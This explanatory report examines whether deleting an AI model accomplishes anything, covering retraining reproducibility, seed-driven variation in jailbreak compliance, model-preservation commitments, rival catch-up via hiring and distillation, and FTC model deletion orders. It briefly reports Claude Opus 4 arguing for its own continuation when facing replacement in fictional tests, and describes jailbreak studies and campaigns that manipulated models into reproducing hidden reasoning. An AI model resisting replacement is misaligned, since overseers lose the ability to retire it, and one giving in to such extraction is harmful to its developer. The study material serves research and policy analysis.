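Before training, the program writes a plan. For every small batch, the plan lists the examples in order, the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and whether the optimiser updates the weights afterwards. During training, the program logs this information in 32 bytes per batch and stores the list of examples separately.

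When a deletion request comes in, the program finds the first training step that used any of the examples to be deleted and loads the last checkpoint before it. It then repeats the training from that checkpoint on a copy of the dataset without those examples. A blank example with zero weight replaces each deleted one, so the remaining examples keep their positions and the batches keep their size. The program also adds up the errors in a batch instead of averaging them, because with an average, removing one example would change how much the others count.

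X tested the method by training three published models further:

| Model | Weights | Examples removed | Original training | Repeat without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162 million | 1,013 of 20,256 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 billion | 400 of 4,000 | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1,013 of 20,256 | 53 minutes | 52 minutes |

X compared each repeat with a reference run that kept the full dataset but gave zero weight to the examples requested for deletion. The weights and the optimiser state matched exactly for all three models, and for three smaller deletion requests on Pythia 160M. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake in the shared code.

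On the smallest model, X also tested removing the examples and packing the rest into new batches. The remaining data was the same, but the resulting weights were different for all four requests. "The model trained without these records" therefore doesn't identify a single set of weights unless someone also specifies the training procedure.

The repeats saved little time because the removed examples were scattered through the training. If *m* examples lie at random positions among *T*, the first is on average at position (*T* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1), so the repeat covers about *m* ÷ (*m* + 1) of the run. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

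X also repeated each run with nothing removed, and got the original weights back every time. For Pythia 2.8B, the log and the list of examples took 4.1 megabytes. Someone with those two files, the starting checkpoint, the dataset and the same hardware and software could delete the trained weights and recreate them in 53 minutes. A developer that keeps such records to prove that it removed somebody's data can therefore use them to recreate the model that included the data. It can't do so if no copy of the examples remains, but X states that the experiment removed them only from the dataset used for the repeat, not from backups or other copies.

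All of X's runs used a single chip, took less than an hour and started from an existing model. X also quotes a warning from the makers of PyTorch, the training software, that results may not be fully reproducible across versions, platforms or devices. Open-1B extends the evidence to pretraining from scratch on 48 chips, although outsiders check that run step by step instead of repeating all of it.

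### How much the behaviour changes

Most developers will have to accept different weights. To see how much else changes, researchers train the same model several times with different seeds.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this for small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They had ten runs for each size, all with the same data and settings. The seed determined the initial weights and the order and grouping of the documents. Within each size, average test scores were close, with two exceptions among the 50 runs. Both were at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training and ended with worse scores. A developer that repeats a successful run can therefore expect a similar score but can't rely on it.

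Individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The runs ended at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a test with four equally likely options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Small models get many questions wrong, so they have a lot of room to disagree. Two models that each get 95% right must agree on at least 90%, so large models should differ less on easy tests.

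Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, which varied widely between seeds. They attribute the variation to small and unreliable bias tests, so it is weak evidence that the models themselves differed.

Refusals are better evidence about behaviour that matters for safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with 1 billion weights each. They started with base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. From each base model they made two models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. They then ran each model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests in wording that may get past a model's training to refuse. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation across prompts between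 the two models' rates of complying, corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data and different seeds | 0.779 |

Models that shared a base model had almost the same weak points. Models from separate runs on the same data were not much more alike than models trained on different data. A model's pattern of weak points was enough to identify its pretraining run among all 75 every time.

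To get the figure of 0.844, the team pretrained one of the models twice more with the original seed, the same initial weights and the same data order. The two new models also used the same hardware and software, so only uncontrolled rounding could make them differ. They still correlated at just 0.851. For that dataset, models with a common base reached 0.985 and models with different seeds 0.814. Rounding alone accounts for nearly four fifths of the drop from 0.985 to 0.814, so keeping the seeds does little good without deterministic software. Donaghy and colleagues describe the weights from a repeated recipe as slightly different, but these refusal results suggest that the differences can be large enough to matter.

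A correlation shows whether two models are weak on the same prompts, but not whether they give in equally often. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) makes a similar point about word predictions and compares the full probability distributions instead. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed the overall rate of giving in separately. The dataset explained 49% of the variation between models in this rate, the particular pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety training 19%. These estimates are rough (the interval for the dataset runs from 12% to 70%), but the data seems to matter more for how often a model gives in than for which prompts it gives in to.

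The experiment's automatic judge missed many refusals when labelling answers, so it put the average rate of giving in at 53%, compared with 28% after a correction. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand and found the same kind of difference between runs. The experiment was also limited to small models whose safety training involved no reinforcement learning. Larger experiments take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues mention a project that trained a model with 7 billion weights ten times, using about 15,000 chip-hours per run.

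### How close the rebuilt model comes

How much of the old model a developer gets back depends on which files it kept:

| What the developer kept | Weights | Capabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint of the final training run | Identical | Identical | Identical |
| Data, initial weights and complete records of a deterministic run | Identical on the same hardware and software | Identical | Identical |
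| Base model and post-training recipe | Different | Probably similar | Very similar in small models |
| Data and code from an ordinary run | Different | Probably similar, unless the run goes wrong | Similar overall, different in detail |

An exact repeat of the original training run produces identical weights, but ordinary retraining does not. Ordinary retraining usually produces a model with similar capabilities, although the evidence for this comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

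Similar behaviour is the least certain. A surviving base model makes it much more likely, but the high correlation in the refusals table comes from models with short, simple post-training. Long reinforcement learning gives two copies of a base model more opportunity to diverge. A late pretraining checkpoint may not be enough to reproduce the behaviour either. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and others in which copies of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text differed in their refusals after identical post-training.

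The capability or fault that prompted a deletion can return in a model with entirely different weights. Suppose a developer deletes a model because it complies with too many harmful requests, then retrains it on the same data. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on a model from another run on the same data. The second model complied about 93% as often as the first. Most of the weakness would therefore return, although the developer would have to test the new model from scratch to find its particular weak points.

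Retraining will probably reproduce a fault that comes from the training data, but it may not reproduce one that comes from an accident during training, such as the jumps in loss in two of the PolyPythias runs. Developers often don't know which kind of fault they have, so they can't count on a second run either to repeat it or to remove it.

### Why keeping the recipe does not preserve a model

A company that wants to bring back a retired model exactly as it was should keep the weights, because retraining will normally produce a different model. Anthropic promised in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

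Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. The first was safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and behaved in concerning ways when it had no other options. The second and third were that some users value a particular model's character even when newer models are more capable, and that researchers can still learn from older models. The last, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

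For most of these purposes, the recipe would be a poor substitute for the weights. A user who misses a model's character wants similar behaviour, which retraining may not produce. A researcher who wants to examine an old model's internals or repeat an experiment on it needs the original weights. If a model has interests, it is unclear whether retraining from the same recipe would serve them.

Keeping weights is also cheap, since even a model with 167 billion weights fits on a single hard disk. Running old models for the public costs far more, and Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. It therefore promised to keep the weights, but not to keep every model publicly available. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record the preferences it expresses, without committing to act on them.

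Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays after it expressed a wish, in its retirement interview, to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

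For most models, retirement means only that customers lose access. Anthropic's developer page *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one no longer available for use, and requests to it fail. Under the 2025 promise, the company still has the weights, so it could put the model back into service without any training.

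## How quickly could a rival without the files build an equivalent?

A rival has none of the developer's checkpoints, so it has to train its own model. It won't get the same weights or exactly the same behaviour, but it can aim for similar capabilities. How long that takes depends on how much the rival knows about the original and how many chips it has.

### If the rival has a stolen recipe

Suppose a thief copies the developer's datasets, code, settings and logs, but no weights. Text takes up little space, so the data would be fairly easy to copy. At about four bytes per token, the training mix for Olmo 3 would take up 24 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

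The rival can then skip most of the experiments. If final training runs take 10% to 23% of research computing, as Denain and Wu estimate, skipping the experiments saves at least three quarters of the computing. The rival still has to repeat the final run and adapt the code to its own cluster without help from the people who wrote it. With as many chips as the developer had, it would need about 51 days to repeat the training of Olmo 3 Think, after perhaps a few weeks of preparation.

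Few rivals have as many chips as the original developer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's chips would need about three years for a training run like GPT-4.5's, and the model would be obsolete long before the run ended. Such a company would do better to use the stolen methods in a smaller model. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to another large developer or a government.

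### If the rival hires former staff

Staff who change jobs can't lawfully take files, but they remember which methods worked and which wasted months. Their new employer lacks the data, the code and the exact settings, so it has to collect and filter its own documents and repeat the small experiments that determine the data mix and the learning rate. It can skip many of the methods its new staff already know don't work.

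A rival can build an equivalent quickly. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral AI in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on Meta's Llama models. That September the company released Mistral 7B, which beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. Anthropic's founders, some of whom had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and by December 2021 they were publishing research on a language model with 52 billion weights.

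Experienced people with enough money therefore needed between five months and a year. The typical time is probably longer, because both companies started with models much smaller than the largest of their day, and start-ups that fail to train a good model get less attention.

A leading developer can make it harder for rivals to hire by paying more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

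### If the rival has only publications and the model's outputs

A rival without the files has to work out the method for itself, but it knows that such a model can be built. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

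A rival needs at least as long as the final training run takes. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. In practice, the rival also has to run experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai can read everything the leading companies publish, but they still spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

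### How long it took to copy GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared misuse. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own full-size version, so withholding the weights had delayed a public equivalent by about six months. They had recreated the training data, which OpenAI hadn't published, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original weights in November.

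The programmer Andrej Karpathy has since reproduced GPT-2 more cheaply. By Karpathy's account, the original training run took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. In July 2024, Karpathy trained a model of the same size in 24 hours on eight H100 chips for $672. In January 2026, matching GPT-2's average score on a set of language tests took about three hours and cost $73. By March it took two hours, mainly because of a better public dataset. The drop from $43,000 to $73 is a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year.

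GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and kept its 175 billion weights private. The Israeli company AI21 Labs announced a model of similar size 15 months later, in August 2021, but sold access to it without releasing the weights. Meta offered researchers its own equivalent, OPT-175B, in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI described GPT-3. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples and did somewhat worse when it did. Meta also published the team's logbook. The training run used 992 chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months.

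GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2, even though OpenAI had explained the basic method for both. It needed well over a hundred times as much computation, and few organisations then had the chips or thought the model worth the money. Two graduates could copy GPT-2 with borrowed computing, but copying GPT-3 required a large company's cluster and engineers on call.

### How far behind the followers are now

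Researchers usually measure how far followers trail leaders by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

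Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days because its score had not changed. It was still the best open model. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other major open models had lags at release ranging from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

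Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, its analysts found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better, on Epoch's own capabilities index, than the best open model available that day. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

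Developers of closed models may be much closer to an equivalent than open-weight developers are. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 all scored between 156.1 and 156.7 on Epoch's index and came out within eight weeks of each other in early 2026. If one of these companies had deleted its model, customers could have found a comparable one at once.

Followers also use less computation. About six months after GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index, within the margin of error of GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of its speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5.

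These lags give a rough estimate of what a deletion achieves against rivals. If followers need *L* months to reach the leader's level, and the leader deletes a model *a* months after releasing it, then

time until a rival has an equivalent ≈ *L* − *a*

If a comparable model becomes available to download four months after the original appears, deleting the original after one month leaves three months before anyone can download an equivalent, and deleting it after five months is too late. This estimate assumes that the deletion doesn't slow rivals down, which is doubtful if they were training their models on the original's answers.

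### Why equal scores may not mean equal models

The lag depends heavily on the tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open model, released in June 2026, had about the same overall capabilities as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Individual results differed much more:

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
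|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The mathematics test is so easy for all three models that it can't show a difference between them. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. A developer can't tune its model to a test it has never seen, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public tests than closed ones do. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared results on nine public and eight private tests. It found that open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight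 to ten months behind on the private ones.

Estimates of the lag also vary by skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the leaders in hacking in October 2026, and about seven months behind in reasoning from photos of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag of four to five months on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall.

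Longer tasks can show a bigger gap. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 cases. Yet by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is well behind on average can sometimes do the same damage.

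In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the leading models, and at least four. He added that this was fewer months than before, but that more happens in each month now. These estimates compare it with released models, so if a leading company keeps its best model private, the true lag is greater.

### How distillation works

Followers can shorten the work by training on a leading model's answers. In distillation, engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The student is usually a base model that already handles language well. An outside company would go about it roughly as follows:

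1. It writes prompts for the abilities it wants, such as fixing code, and varies them thousands of times.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or asking the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, with the same loss as in pretraining.
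5. It tests the student, finds its weak subjects and collects more answers on those.

A developer that owns the teacher can do better, because it can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". The stored text contains only "Canberra". With the full list, the engineers can train the student to reduce

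Σₖ *q*ₖ × ln(*q*ₖ ÷ *p*ₖ)

where *q*ₖ is the teacher's probability for token *k* and *p*ₖ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree. Each example then carries more information, but outsiders rarely have access to all the probabilities.

Training the student takes much less time than collecting and checking the answers it learns from. Epoch AI cites about 4 billion tokens as enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. At the speed of the Olmo 3 cluster, training a 32-billion-weight student on that much text once would take about 33 minutes.

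The result depends on the student's size. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, into several of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
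| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight student had nearly caught up on the easier mathematics test, but not on the other two tests.

Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning. To become reliable over long tasks, a model generally has to learn from its own attempts, so the rival still needs problems, scoring programs and chips. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, except for narrow skills.

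### What the companies disclosed in 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

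The companies bought access through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

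How much the followers gained depends partly on how many tokens they obtained. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion, 25 times as many as were used to distil R1. That works out at about 7,700 tokens per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, they would total little more than 1 billion tokens. That is hardly enough to explain DeepSeek's abilities by itself, though DeepSeek may have collected far more from other companies.

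In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had identified, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and that this was the core of their development strategy. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI then described a campaign that began in early July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that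 the company offered no hard evidence.

All the accusers have an interest in the matter. American companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses the disclosures to argue for limits on chip exports. The account and traffic figures come from the companies' own records and are probably accurate. The claim that distillation explains most of the followers' progress is much less certain, because these developers also do original research and large training runs.

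Collecting data for distillation has since become harder. In October, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers obtained by about 90% to 99%. A rival would then need ten to a hundred times as long to collect the same amount. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

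Withdrawing a model stops rivals from collecting more of its answers, but the developer can't find or erase the answers they have already stored. A rival can no longer use the withdrawn model to grade its student model's attempts or explain the problems the student gets wrong, so it has to rely on a fixed set of answers. That is unlikely to delay it for long if it collected 100 billion tokens before the withdrawal.

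### Is know-how the real barrier?

If data, code and answers are this easy to obtain, a leading developer's protection may be the experience of its staff. The best-known argument for this kind of protection comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. The American designers they interviewed said that newcomers learned judgment from experienced colleagues and from nuclear tests, including when not to trust a computer simulation.

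MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on the history of how the atomic bomb spread. The original American project took about three years, and the Soviet and British projects took longer even though both had knowledge from it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but didn't test its own until August 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and its project still took from January 1947 to October 1952.

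"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) concluded that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent parts of it. A later case supports this. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had lost the knowledge needed to make a material for its W76 warhead, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. The government eventually made the material again, at considerable expense.

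Some of this applies to AI. Meta had OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and plenty of chips, but its engineers still had to deal with dozens of failures while training their own version. If OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger base models, as gw suggests, even the leader's experience doesn't automatically carry over to a bigger training run.

But the argument depends on practice ending, and deleting one model doesn't end it. The company's engineers go on to train the next model, and its competitors keep training their own. People also take their experience with them when they change employers. AI developers publish working code, which weapons laboratories did not, and a beginner can practise on a model like GPT-2 for under $100. The nuclear delays are also weaker evidence than they look, because the Soviet Union and Britain had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test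 anything. The closer parallel to that work is a rival's need for chips.

A long international halt to large training runs would test the argument better. Research on small models would preserve much of the field's knowledge, but working with eight chips does not teach anyone how to keep 100,000 working together. The first large run after a ten-year halt might well go badly. For a single deletion, the evidence suggests that missing know-how delays a well-funded rival by months, while a shortage of chips can do so by years.

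### AI systems that design the experiments

AI may now be reducing the know-how a rival needs. Part of what experienced researchers know is which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on this skill using eight new research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

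The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding model and the same limits. They took the best human attempt on each task as the standard and calculated

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needs 20 chip-hours and the model needs ten, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, reached 0.03. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

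This could save a rival without the recipe a lot of computing. Suppose that experiments take 90% of its research computing and the final run takes 10%. With a multiplier of 2.3, the experiments would shrink from 90 units to 39, and the total from 100 to 49. If the multiplier doubled twice more, the experiments would take about ten units, the same as the final run. Better experiments wouldn't shrink the final run, so access to chips would matter more relative to experience.

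The calculation is optimistic, because TasteVal's tasks are easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. None of the submissions the researchers examined contained a truly new component, and although the models reached an expert's score faster, the quality of the final results showed no acceleration.

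*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The agents, however, fell well short. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. A rival copying a known model needs less originality because it already knows the goal is achievable, but it still needs concrete approaches that work.

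Leading companies can use the same AI systems to do research as their followers, and can run more of them, so the followers may never catch up. That matters less when a rival is trying to match a deleted model, because the model's capabilities no longer change. AI systems that do research can help the rival reach that level sooner, even while the leaders get further ahead.

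## What have deletion orders and settlements required so far?

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy trained models since 2019. Lawyers call this a model deletion order, algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction. Most known examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They concern face recognition, targeted advertising and similar systems, not large language models. They generally let the company keep its training code, staff and lawfully collected data.

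Before late 2019, when a company misused personal data, the FTC would typically fine it and perhaps make it delete the data, but the company could keep using whatever it had built with them. In September 2019, for example, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because YouTube would keep the improvements the data had made to its predictive algorithm. Two months later, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy its algorithms as well as its data. The law review article *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) treats this as the first model deletion order.

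When Wilf-Townsend wrote, nobody had challenged the FTC's authority to issue these orders. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and, according to the Benton Institute, never responded to the complaint. The other companies settled. Judges signed several of the settlements, but no judge has had to decide exactly what a settlement requires a company to destroy, so the settlements' wording is the best guide.

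### The orders from 2019 to 2024

A dash means that the deletion terms don't mention the item.

| Order | Data | Derived models | Code | Third parties' copies | Future conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | All data from one Facebook app | Yes, with any other work product | Only if it came from the data | Sworn list of recipients | Permanent ban on benefiting from the data |
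| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from closed accounts; face data of users who hadn't consented | Yes | – | – | Consent before training on app users' photos |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without parental consent | Yes | – | – | Limit on how long it may keep new data |
| Ring, 2023 | Labelled recordings and face data from before March 2018 | Yes, if identifiable and if deletion is feasible | – | – | Limits on staff viewing recordings |
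| Edmodo, 2023 | Children's data without parental or school consent | Yes | – | – | Ban on benefiting from the old data without consent |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Inactive child accounts, some recordings and location data | No | – | – | No training on data that users have asked Amazon to delete |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Customers' photos and videos | Yes | – | Rite Aid must tell recipients to delete | Five-year ban on face recognition for surveillance |
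| Avast, 2024 | Browsing data | Yes | "Software" based on the data | Covers a subsidiary | Ban on selling browsing data for advertising |

The Cambridge Analytica order is the broadest. The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days to destroy the Facebook data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came from it, even in part. The company also had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone it had shared any of this with. Cambridge Analytica no longer had a business in which to use the models, but the FTC also reached separate settlements with Aleksandr Kogan, who had built the app that collected the data, and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive. Both had to delete the data and any related work product, so neither could lawfully take a copy to a new firm.

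WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that the settlement required WW to pay a $1.5 million penalty and delete the children's data and any models developed with it. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, emphasised the destruction of algorithms when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the settlement, but a commentary on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms, if any, this covered. WW may have had no such model to delete.

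Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, agreed to similar terms. The order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) gave the company 60 days to destroy the data and 90 days to destroy the models. It also set a $6 million penalty, which Edmodo did not have to pay because it lacked the money.

Ring, a maker of home security cameras, got more lenient terms. Its employees and contractors had watched and labelled customers' recordings for research and development. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023) covers only models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as products of this labelling. Under such terms, a company with poor records of which data went into which model would have less to delete.

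Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", a phrase the order doesn't define. Its chief executive then had to identify the model and explain the difficulty in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Erasing a file from a company's own servers is rarely infeasible, so the exception probably matters most for models built into customers' devices or other software.

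Amazon, Ring's owner, kept its existing models when it settled a case about its voice assistant, Alexa, that summer. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings and used them to train Alexa to understand children. The FTC announced a $25 million penalty and a ban on creating or improving any "data product" with recordings and location data that users had asked Amazon to delete. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* defined the term broadly enough to include predictions made from the data and any service the data had improved. But the ban applied only to future use of the data, so it did not cover models already trained on the recordings. Amazon could apparently develop new versions of those models too, since that would not require the recordings again. Some commentators count this as a model deletion order, but Wilf-Townsend does not.

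The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face-recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the photos and videos and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Because Rite Aid had bought the technology from outside suppliers, it also had to tell other companies to delete what they had received or developed. That is more than most of the orders require, but a supplier that was not party to the case could still refuse.

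Avast, an antivirus company that sold its users' browsing data, had to delete models, algorithms and software based on that data. Orders against the location data sellers X-Mode (2024), Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics (both January 2025) also covered derived data. But that same month, the FTC settled with the video game company Cognosphere over unlawfully collected data and apparently did not ask for model deletion.

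Companies usually get 90 days to destroy the models and must then confirm under oath that they have. They may keep anything required by another legal duty, such as evidence for a pending lawsuit, so a copy of a supposedly destroyed model can lawfully exist for years. Everalbum and Edmodo had to tell the FTC about any such copies and delete them within 30 days of the duty ending. In the Cambridge Analytica case, the deadline for any data held by the British privacy regulator ran from the day the company got it back.

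### Do "models or algorithms" include checkpoints and code?

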